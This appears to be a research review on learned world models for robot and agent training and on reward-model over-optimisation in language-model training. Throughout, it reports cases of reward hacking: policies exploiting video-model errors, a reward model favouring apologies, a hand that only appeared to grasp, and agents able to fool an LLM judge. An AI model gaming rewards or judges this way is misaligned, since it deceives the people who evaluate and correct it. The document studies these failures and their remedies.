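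*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a surrogate should learn to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. Suppose two designs have true scores of 9 and 10. A surrogate that predicts 9.6 and 9.4 has an average squared error of only 0.36 but ranks the worse design higher. One that predicts 5 and 7 ranks them correctly, even though its average squared error is 12.5.

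Their method trains the surrogate h on pairs in which x₁ is better than x₂, with the loss

max(0, 0.4 − [h(x₁) − h(x₂)])

This is zero once the better design's score is at least 0.4 higher. Most pairs combine a design from the best fifth of the data with one from the rest, so the surrogate is trained mainly to recognise good designs and does not have to learn the exact scores of bad ones.

Lyu and colleagues support this with upper limits on how often a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. For a surrogate that predicts scores, the limit contains the factor 8/g², where g is the smallest gap in true score between near-optimal designs and the others. If g is 0.1, the factor is 800. The limit for a ranking surrogate has no such factor. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because only the ranking limit includes a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the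 pairs that matter. Lyu and colleagues claim an advantage for ranking only if the gap is small, the surrogate ranks its training pairs well and the mismatch is moderate.

On five Design-Bench tasks, their method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven recent methods. An earlier ranking method, RaM, came second with 2.6, and ROOT came third with 3.0. On DNA sequences of eight letters, the best design in the data scored 0.439, compared with 0.988 for their method and 0.982 for RaM. The differences between these three methods are often smaller than the variation between runs, so the results are stronger evidence for ranking in general than for this version of it.

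Ranking doesn't remove the need to extrapolate. In Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the limit on ranking errors grows with the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of a stronger limitation. For some families of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a surrogate can achieve a small average error, and anyone who can query the functions can easily minimise them. Yet with any practical number of recorded samples, no method can guarantee a result much less than 0.5 above the minimum. Almost all the samples look the same wherever the minimum is, so a surrogate can be accurate nearly everywhere without helping to locate the minimum.

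Qian and colleagues prove that, in several cases, the surrogate only has to be accurate on the options the optimiser evaluates to guarantee a minimum result. One case is choosing ten items from a larger set when each addition brings diminishing returns, as with sensors whose coverage overlaps. A greedy method, which adds the best remaining item each time, achieves at least 65% of the best possible value if it knows the true values. That guarantee falls to 59% if the surrogate is within 1% of the truth for every set the method evaluates, and to 30% if it is within 10%.

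The optimiser's path depends on the surrogate, so a team can't know in advance where the predictions need to be accurate, and checking them afterwards takes new tests. When mistakes have serious consequences, Lyu and colleagues suggest that it may be better for a method to reject doubtful designs, or to propose none, than to search for the highest score.

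## Do today's video world models and language-model simulators get exploited?

Video world models can be exploited. When a robot policy trains inside one, its success rate in the model can keep rising while its real success rate lags behind, and at least one policy learned a useless movement because the model evaluated it incorrectly. Training in these models has still raised real success rates, in some tests by much more than using the same number of real runs for direct training. Refitting the model to the new policy's behaviour helped to close the gap between simulated and real success rates. For language agents, short training runs with simulated tools improved performance in real software and showed no sign of serious exploitation, although an agent could learn to rely on patterns specific to the simulator.

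### A video model in place of the robot

Many robot policies are now *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They first learn by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them further, but it needs many attempts, and on a real robot someone has to supervise each one and reset the scene. Several teams therefore train the policy inside a video model, much as Dreamer 4 did for Minecraft.

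For the robot arm and the cup, an imagined attempt would go like this:

1. The program gives the video model a recorded image of the arm and the cup.
2. The policy receives the latest image and outputs a short sequence of movements.
3. The video model generates the images that a camera would record during those movements.
4. A success detector, usually a separate network trained on labelled images, checks whether the newest image shows the finished task. If it does, the attempt earns a reward of 1 and ends.
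5. Otherwise the program returns to step 2, using the generated images as input.

Most of these teams update the policy with GRPO, a model-free method that runs a group of attempts from the same starting image and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so GRPO makes the actions in those two more likely and the actions in the other six less likely.

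Suppose the gripper closes a few millimetres short of the handle. In most recordings of a gripper closing near a cup, the cup then rises, so the video model may generate a rising cup here too. The detector correctly detects a lifted cup in the generated image. The failed grasp therefore gets the same reward as a successful one, and the update strengthens it just as much.

### WoVR's results

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call such a mismatch between imagined and real outcomes a "hallucination". They tested their remedies mainly on LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten robot tasks each. The starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task. Each method could then use 2,500 runs in LIBERO per suite, about 250 per task.

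One method used these runs to train the policy directly with GRPO. WMPO, an earlier world-model method, used them all to fit a video model and then trained the policy entirely inside it. WoVR fitted its video model to 1,500 runs, trained the policy in it, and then used the other 1,000 to collect data with the improved policy. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
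|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Direct training | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that its world model was not reliable enough for tasks of that length, which fits what is known about compounding error. There was less room to improve when the starting policy had learned from all the demonstrations instead of one per task. The average rose from 88.1% to 89.7% with direct training, 92.4% with WMPO and 96.0% with WoVR.

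Direct training did poorly partly because it used GRPO. Like PPO, GRPO learns from fresh runs and makes little use of old ones, so 250 runs per task is very little data for it. The comparison therefore resembles the early ones between PETS and PPO, and a direct method designed to reuse data might have done better.

The "real" environment in this test, LIBERO, is itself a hand-written physics simulator, so the video model was imitating software with cleaner images and more regular physics than a laboratory bench.

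Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on two physical arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. On a Franka Panda, which picked up a banana, put bread in a toaster and opened a drawer, the average success rate was 51.1% with imitation only, 64.5% with WMPO and 80.0% with WoVR. On an AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, the rates were 15.5%, 18.9% and 28.9%. Each average comes from 90 trials, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of six or seven points. WoVR's gain over imitation on the Franka is far too large to be chance, but its ten-point lead over WMPO on the Piper could be due to chance.

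### WoVR's three remedies

WoVR makes its generated video steadier by always giving the video model the first image of the run along with the four most recent ones. The first image keeps the layout of the scene fixed, while the recent ones show the current movement. Training adds a little noise to the recent images only, so that the model learns to cope with flaws in its own output. Without the first image, objects drifted and disappeared in long rollouts, and after 512 frames a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images was about twice as large.

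Some imagined rollouts start from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. The program picks one starting time per task, based on when the original policy tends to run into difficulty, so nobody has to choose the images by hand. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a rollout from the beginning of the task ended in an imagined success although the real attempt had failed, while a rollout from just before the critical moment correctly showed the failure. MBPO's short rollouts from stored states work on the same principle.

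After the first phase of training, the program runs the improved policy in the real environment and refits the video model with the recordings. Before the refit, the policy's success rate in the model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards, the two rates agreed more closely.

Removing these parts one at a time shows how much each contributes. The figures are averages over the Spatial and Object suites:

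| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.0 |
| WMPO, 2,500 runs of the original policy | 66.6 |
| WoVR, 1,500 runs of the original policy | 75.8 |
| WoVR, 2,500 runs of the original policy | 77.5 |
| WoVR without starts near the difficult part | 79.7 |
| Full WoVR | 82.5 |

Data from another thousand runs of the original policy raised the success rate by 1.7 points, while data from a thousand runs of the improved policy raised it by 6.7. The model already had plenty of data on the original policy's behaviour but lacked data on the improved policy's. Ross and Bagnell's loop collects part of each round's data with the current policy for the same reason.

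But refitting added less to the total gain than the other changes did. With the same 2,500 runs of the original policy, WoVR was already 11 points ahead of WMPO. Most of that lead probably comes from the better video model, since starting near the difficult part added only about three points to the full method.

### Failures that look like successes

A video model is most likely to mislead a policy about attempts that almost work. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that existing models such as Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2 often showed the robot succeeding when small errors in its movements had made the real attempt fail. One likely reason is that most robot datasets were collected for imitation learning and contain mainly successes.

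They therefore built a dataset of successes and *near-successes*, attempts that fail because the gripper is slightly out of position. It has 35,000 simulated examples for general training and roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. They also had the video model predict the reward from the same internal features it uses to generate images. This trains the features to separate success from failure, which training only for realistic images does little to encourage.

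To test the model, they gave it the actions from recorded attempts and checked whether the generated video ended in the same outcome as the real attempt. With 50 attempts per task, the percentages that matched were:

| Training | LIBERO task 1 | LIBERO task 2 | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without near-successes | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| Without reward prediction | 68 | 70 | 80 |
| Full method | 92 | 90 | 90 |

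Without near-successes, the model's predictions for the physical robot were little better than a coin toss. Across eight tasks, the full method's videos matched the true outcome 88.5% of the time, and its predicted rewards matched it 87.25% of the time.

An accuracy of about 90% may not be enough to train a policy that usually fails. On one of the physical tasks, picking up a cup and putting it on a plate, the starting policy succeeded in 13.3% of trials. If the model gets 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong, then out of 100 imagined attempts, about 12 would be successes that the model shows correctly, and about 9 would be failures that it shows as successes. More than 40% of the rewarded attempts would then be false. With the same model, the share would be only 10% for a policy that succeeds half the time. The share can also grow during training, because the policy learns to repeat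 whatever earned a reward.

On the other physical task, pushing a cube into a dustpan, the policy did exploit the model. After the first round of training, it adopted movements such as passing in front of the cube because the model mispredicted their effects. Liu and colleagues call this "reward hacking". They ran the policy on the robot, added the recordings to the dataset, refitted the model and trained again from the original policy. The new model predicted these cases better, and the new policy pushed the cube more precisely.

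| Physical task | Imitation only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put cup on plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push cube into dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The policy that exploited the model was still better than the one it replaced. Each success rate comes from 30 trials, so any single step in the table is uncertain, though the total gain over two rounds is large on both tasks.

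Task length is part of the remaining difficulty. Liu and colleagues found that image quality fell steadily and was very poor at around 300 frames, so they left out LIBERO's long tasks, which take 300 to 400 frames. On the six shorter LIBERO tasks they tried, policies trained in the model had success rates between 91.9% and 100%, compared with averages of 98% to 99% for policies trained in LIBERO itself.

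The method saves supervision more than time. Generating 24 frames took about six seconds on a server of Nvidia H100 chips, and training a policy for one task took 25 to 35 hours, but nobody had to stand next to the robot.

### Reducing rewards for doubtful rollouts

Refitting takes more real runs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the video model fixed and instead lower the reward when a rollout looks unreliable. They train another network to estimate how far a generated clip departs from what would really have happened. Its training targets come from recorded runs, where the true images are available. For each clip, the program compares the generated and true images by content, depth and movement, adds a measure of image quality, and combines the four into a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The trained network then predicts H without seeing the true images, so the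 program can use it during imagined rollouts. The reward becomes

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

where α sets the strength of the adjustment.

The network detects hallucinations quite well. People labelled 50 clips, 18 of them as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one accurate one, the network scored the hallucinated clip higher 94% of the time. Using poorer image quality to identify the hallucinated clip worked only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips in this small sample tended to look sharper. Anyone judging the model by image quality would therefore have tended to trust the wrong clips.

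The adjustment is mild. MOPO subtracts a penalty, which can make a doubtful success score worse than a failure. Here the reward is multiplied by a factor that never falls below zero, so a false success never scores worse than a failure. GRPO weakens the effect further because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose each attempt gets a single reward, and only one of eight attempts appears to succeed. Its advantage is about 2.5 whether its adjusted reward is 1 or 0.7. The adjustment matters only if the group contains other successes. With one trustworthy success at 1 and one doubtful one at 0.7, the advantages are about 2.0 and 1.2, instead of 1.6 each. Weak policies need this protection most, but they get the least of it because they rarely succeed twice in a group.

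On three LIBERO suites, HaWMPO's average success rate was 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for WMPO and 60.9% for a version of WoVR that never refits its model. The full WoVR averaged 80.8% on the same suites in its own tests, but the set-ups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The adjustment helped most on the Spatial suite, where it added 8 points. On the Goal suite, it slightly lowered the success rate at α = 0.3 but raised it to 66.2% at α = 1. Chen and colleagues compared these settings by running the policies in LIBERO, so a team without real trials could not choose α this way.

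A physical G1 robot also attempted two tasks, putting a tissue in a box and putting headphones on a stand. It succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with HaWMPO, 29 with WoVR and 27 with imitation only. These differences are too small to establish that the adjustment helps on real robots.

### Several cameras and longer tasks

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extends WoVR to policies that use several cameras and to tasks with several stages. The new video model has to generate matching views from the robot's head and wrists. To show the model where each movement leads, the program calculates the gripper's future position from the joint commands and draws it as a coloured circle in each view.

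The policy also needs the positions of the robot's joints. WoVR+ assumes that each joint reaches the position the policy commanded, which avoids training another model to predict the joint positions. The assumption would be wrong whenever something blocks the arm, and a policy trained this way might not learn to notice the blockage.

Exploration can also cause hallucinations. To discover better movements, the training method adds random noise to the policy's actions. When it adds separate noise to each position in a planned sequence, the arm trembles, which few recordings show, and the video model predicts the movement badly. WoVR+ adds the same noise to every position in the sequence, so the whole movement shifts in one direction. The arm explores just as far from its usual positions but moves smoothly and stays closer to what the model can predict.

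For long tasks, WoVR+ starts imagined rollouts from recorded images of the beginning of each stage and rewards each stage separately. On the hardest test, packaging a phone in four stages, this training raised the success rate on the full task from 30% to 75%. If the four stages were equally hard, the initial 30% would mean that each succeeded about 74% of the time and that about 40% of attempts reached the last stage. Rollouts that reached it from the start of the task could carry errors built up over three imagined stages, which starting at the last stage avoids.

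The average success rate was 16.7 points higher than with imitation across six tasks on real robots, and 21 points higher on two tasks in a hand-written simulator. Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the video models predicted the results of exploratory actions. Their model did better than the alternatives on most measures, but all the models tested lost accuracy over 200 frames. So WoVR+ makes long tasks practical mainly because it doesn't rely on the model to simulate them from start to finish.

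### Should people write the simulator instead?

Some researchers expect robots to be trained in hand-built simulators rather than learned ones. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robot training will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. He thinks imitation leaves policies unreliable and that people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" in an approach he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which involves recreating real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, training there and returning to the robot.

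Companies are investing in this approach. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announces the company's acquisition of SceniX, a start-up that turns real robots and rooms into simulations. World Labs aims to make many controllable variations of one physical task, so that robotics teams can train policies and find failures before using the hardware.

The best evidence for hand-built simulators comes from robot walking. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure used simulation to train a robot to walk in 2025. Figure reported that it gathered years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours and that the real robot then walked without any adjustment. But Lee says the strategy works less well for many other tasks.

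The essay *learned sims* takes the opposite view, predicting that hand-built simulators will stop improving, as hand-designed computer vision did before deep learning, because nobody can write down the physics of everything a robot might meet. Its examples include an egg cracking and sizzling in a pan and a brush leaving a streak of paint on a wall. Learned models do not yet handle such materials well either. On the Piper arm, WoVR raised the success rate for folding a towel from 10% to only 20% (from three of 30 trials to six).

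An optimiser can exploit both video models and physics simulators, but their errors differ. In a video model, a cup can vanish or turn into a different cup after 300 frames. This doesn't happen in a physics simulator, but if the friction is wrong, it is wrong in every run, and a policy can learn a grip that works only at that friction. Engineers often vary the friction at random between runs so that the policy has to find a grip that works across the whole range. Raising the temperature in the Doom experiment was similar, in that it made precise tricks fail too often to be worth learning. A video model has no separate friction setting that engineers could vary.

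*Discussion and Open Problems*, part of a survey of the gap between simulation and reality in robotics, says researchers don't yet know how a robot can best learn from a simulator with the wrong settings. It also argues that reducing the performance lost on the real robot matters more than making the simulator realistic. As the work on objective mismatch would suggest, a simulator can get the colour of a cup wrong and still be adequate.

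Nobody has yet run a large comparison of hand-built and learned simulators given the same real data and engineering effort. Until someone does, the sensible choice depends on the task. A hand-built simulator suits rigid objects whose physics is already known, and a learned one is more useful where coding the physics by hand would take longer than recording real examples.

### Simulated tools and web pages

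Developers of language agents, programs in which a language model uses software to carry out tasks, face the same choice between a real environment and a learned one. An agent for an airline might look up a customer, search for flights and change a booking. To train it by trial and error, a developer needs working copies of the tools it uses and must reset them after every attempt. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) therefore proposes learned environments for digital tasks as well as for robots.

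A second language model can simulate the software that an agent uses. When the agent requests a customer's details, the simulator writes a reply in the right format, with an invented name, address and booking number. For a shopping agent, it can write the page that would appear after a click. The simulator has no database, so it must reread the conversation to keep its replies consistent. If its replies show two free seats on a flight and later show the flight as full, with no bookings in between, the agent gets feedback that no real system would give.

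Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used this idea in two ways in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. In the first, called Simia-SFT, GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote complete examples of an agent at work, including the user's requests and the tools' replies. From about 5,000 existing customer-service examples, they produced 90,000 new ones, which smaller models then learned to imitate.

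The test was τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. These are the average success rates in per cent:

| Model | Before training | After imitation of simulated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 40.1 |

GPT-4o scored 54.2. Training Qwen3-8B on only the original 5,000 examples gave 35.7, so the simulated examples helped a lot. Part of the gain probably comes from imitating the stronger models that wrote the simulated examples.

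Imitation gives an agent little opportunity to exploit the simulator, because the agent never chooses its own actions during training. In the second method, Simia-RL, the agent chooses its actions and o4-mini writes the tools' replies. At the end, o4-mini also judges whether the task succeeded and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent could therefore gain by getting o4-mini to invent a convenient reply or to mark an unfinished task as complete.

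In these tests there is no sign that this did serious harm. On τ²-Bench, the extra training raised Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.0 and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1 to 42.8. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks that involve one or more programs, Li and colleagues could compare the simulated environment with the real one. The agent practised on tasks with one program and then took a test on tasks with two or three:

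| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Then practice in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Then practice in the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Training in the simulated environment produced a better agent than training in the real one, apparently because the simulator gave more helpful feedback. When the agent made a mistake, the real software returned a short, fixed error message. The simulator's messages described the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct itself and earn the reward. A less faithful environment can therefore be better for training, provided that what the agent learns still works in the real one.

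The training was also short, at 64 update steps. A longer run might have given the agent time to discover what o4-mini wrongly accepts, as WoVR's imagined and real success rates drifted apart over the course of training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may behave differently from real systems.

### Simulated users

A developer can remove most of these weaknesses by using real software and checking the result exactly. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 tasks in over 2,000 small environments, each with a working database. Language models wrote the business rules, and the program turned them into checks inside the database. If the agent tries to book a sixth person on a tour for five, the database rejects the booking, whatever argument the agent gives.

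The reward comes from the database too. The program counts how many rows differ between the current state and the target state, and measures progress as

progress = 1 − (rows that still differ) / (rows that differed at the start)

with a minimum of 0. Each successful action earns the change in progress, and each attempt to break a rule earns a penalty. If four rows differ at the start and the agent corrects one, it earns 0.25. If it then spoils that row again, it loses 0.25. A task counts as complete only if no row differs, apart from technical entries such as time stamps. Zeng and colleagues chose this design partly because agents trained with a language model as judge can learn to hold convincing conversations without changing the data as they should.

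After imitation and reinforcement learning on these tasks, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7%.

The environment still uses a language model to simulate the customer, and the agent has to find out what that customer wants. The agent could learn to rely on patterns in the model's replies, even though the tools are real and the rewards are exact.

If the simulated customer always gives the booking number when asked and never changes her mind, an agent can earn full reward without learning to check an ambiguous request or to recover when the customer corrects herself. The database does end up in the right state, so the agent has not cheated, but its policy depends on how this customer behaves, just as a robot's grip can depend on one value of friction. Some of the tasks Zeng and colleagues generated involve customers who are stubborn or hold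 false beliefs, which should reduce this risk.

The same concern applies to the test, because τ²-Bench also uses a language model to play the customer. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 at its least random setting for this role. A high score shows that an agent can serve that simulated customer with working tools, but it doesn't measure how well the agent would serve real people, who forget their booking numbers and lose patience.

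## How does exploiting a model compare with exploiting a learned reward?

A learned reward and a learned model of the environment fail in a similar way. A program searches for high scores on a stand-in, and the gap between score and true value tends to widen as it searches harder. The main difference is that a real trial shows what happened, which can correct a wrong prediction about the environment, but doesn't show whether people would approve of the result. Researchers have measured the widening gap much more carefully for learned rewards than for learned models of the environment.

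### Learned rewards and reward hacking

A designer can write down a reward for lifting a cup, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore train a *reward model*, a network that predicts people's judgements. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. If the network scores the responses r₁ and r₂, its implied probability that people prefer the first is

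1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen over it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more likely, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The dynamics are known exactly, because each new word is added to the text. Only the reward is learned, so this is a good setting for studying reward errors on their own.

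*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a typical error, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The language model kept getting high scores by apologising until training collapsed.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A stand-in reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding every room equally also reverses a ranking if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, earns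 more reward than cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a stand-in reward that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends this result to learned dynamics.

Other researchers use a less strict definition, which ignores harmless reversals. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires only that the stand-in correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, by this definition, hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the stand-in earns less true reward than the base policy.

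### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation against a learned reward gets stronger. Measuring this normally takes many human judgements, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one.

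The simpler of their two search methods was best-of-n, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. They measured how far this moves the policy by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to produce its responses than the old one. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

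true reward = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how quickly it turns into a loss. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Responses drawn | Divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

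The small model's score keeps rising, while the true reward falls back to the starting policy's level. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), fitted better.

The gold score peaked higher with larger reward models. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing useful. The policy with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, as the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

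Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to random error in the scores, as in the optimiser's curse, but they attribute most of the decline to responses that are unlike the training data.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation persists across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that reward models that reason before scoring judge held-out responses better than those that score at once, but that this advantage often reverses when a policy optimises against them. This resembles objective mismatch in learned dynamics.

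The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses with normally distributed true rewards. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The best of m such responses beats the average by about √(2 ln m) standard deviations, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. Searching further adds no information beyond what the comparisons contain. The limit on divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, which means raising the limit by only about 2.3 when there are ten times as many comparisons.

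Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the best achievable gain by about 40%. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The result is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

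Average true reward can also hide a type of failure that is becoming more common. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies trained with learned visual rewards, and reports a case in which the overall success rate rose while one kind of failure became more frequent.

### Is there a similar curve for learned dynamics?

Nobody seems to have fitted a comparable formula to learned dynamics, though several experiments show parts of such a curve. For example, in Tian, Wen and Li's planning test on the Wall task, success rose and then fell as the search continued.

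*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports a much steeper fall. The researchers trained a policy for a battle game with ten heroes, using imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps. When they trained it further, its real win rate fell to nearly zero within a few updates, whatever the learning rate, while its results in the model kept improving. The policy was learning to stop fighting, so kills and deaths in the real game also fell, but no measurement inside the model revealed this.

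The closest equivalent of best-of-n is in *Search or Scoring?* (2026), which uses a world model to choose among varying numbers of action sequences. Having more sequences to choose from raised success from 47% to 63% on the simulated robot tasks where the model ranked sequences most accurately, but lowered it from 42% to 32% on those where the model ranked them least accurately.

Other results show no decline. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot policy proposed actions and a world model chose among them. Success stopped improving beyond 16 proposals. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), wider searches raised success with the same scoring rule. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, one large search succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for repeated small ones.

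A general curve would also need a measure of how hard the optimiser has searched. Divergence between policies is a less suitable measure here than for single responses, because a small change in a robot's actions can lead to very different states many steps later.

### Which errors does reality correct?

When a robot arm tries to grip a cup, the next camera image shows whether the cup moved as predicted. Every real step therefore provides data for correcting the dynamics model without human labelling, at least for the states the policy visits and the things its sensors record. A reward model can be corrected only if somebody judges the result, and that judgment may also be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More labels from people watching the same camera view would have reinforced the mistake.

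This difference is smaller when the goal is easy to measure, as when a scale under the cup could show whether the arm lifted it. No instrument can measure whether an answer was helpful, so if a reward model has learned its judges' mistakes, the data may never reveal them.

Dynamics errors also compound over a rollout, while a wrong reward leaves the later states unchanged. With an effective horizon of 20, a reward error of at most 0.01 per step changes a policy's predicted return by at most 0.2. By Lobel and Parr's limit, a 1% error in the next-state probabilities can change it by up to 3.2. But a policy can collect a large reward error repeatedly. If the reward model wrongly gives 1 point per step for holding the gripper in front of the camera, staying there can add as much as 20 points to the predicted return.

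### Do the same remedies work?

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy diverges from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, and it didn't produce a better policy at any given divergence. They warn that the result may depend on their settings. A divergence penalty discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones. The penalties in MOPO and MOReL depend instead on the environment model's uncertainty, so the policy can change a lot where the data are good.

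Ensembles of reward models, like ensembles of dynamics models, miss errors that all their members share, and networks trained on the same judges' labels will all learn those judges' mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, averaged the scores of reward models from successive rounds of training. With small reward models, this worked no better than using only the latest one. With larger models, it worked nearly as well as their best method, which was to train one model on all the labels collected so far.

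Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in which they collected new labels on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy again. At high divergence, the true reward fell below the starting policy's after one round but stayed above it after four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in every training setup they tried.

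Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the true reward. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, doubling the number of rounds adds about 0.35 each time.

In Wolf and colleagues' tests, retraining the reward model did not reliably correct a policy that had already over-optimised. The most robust choice was to restart from the original policy in every round, as the World-VLA-Loop researchers did after their robot policy exploited a video model. The labels in Wolf and colleagues' tests came from a gold reward model, so the results don't cover errors in human judgement, which new labels might not fix.

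New data can improve dynamics models more directly. In *Rollback* (2026), updating a world model during training reduced its image error on all 64 test episodes, by a third on average. In the battle game, policies trained in a model updated with fresh play had a win rate 9.2 percentage points higher in real games.

The choice of new data matters too. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repaired robot world models that often predicted success after actions that had actually failed. They compared training on fresh failures from the current policy with training on an equal number of "counterfactual" failures, whose outcomes they verified by execution. The gap between the values the model gave to successes and failures was 0.124 after training on the counterfactual failures and 0.014 after training on the fresh ones.

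### When both are learned

Many video-based systems learn both the dynamics and the reward. A false success can then come from either the video model or the success detector. More footage of real attempts may fix the video model without improving the detector.

In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of the success detector and the video model separately. They first ran the detector on 500 videos from the simulator that served as the real environment. It labelled 24 of 224 failures as successes and missed 8 of 276 successes, so the estimated success rate was 58.4% instead of the actual 55.2%. People then compared generated videos with simulator videos of the same actions. On one bowl-placement task, the original video model showed the wrong outcome of the grasp in 10 of 30 cases. An improved version, trained to match the course of whole recorded attempts, was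 wrong in 7. The video model therefore seems to have been the larger source of error, although the two tests used different videos.

They also checked whether the combined errors grew during training. At three points, they replayed the policy's imagined actions in the simulator and measured how well the rewards matched the true outcomes, on a scale that gives equal weight to successes and failures:

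| Training round | Original video model | Improved video model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 70% |
| 25 | 68% | 73% |
| 50 | 80% | 86% |

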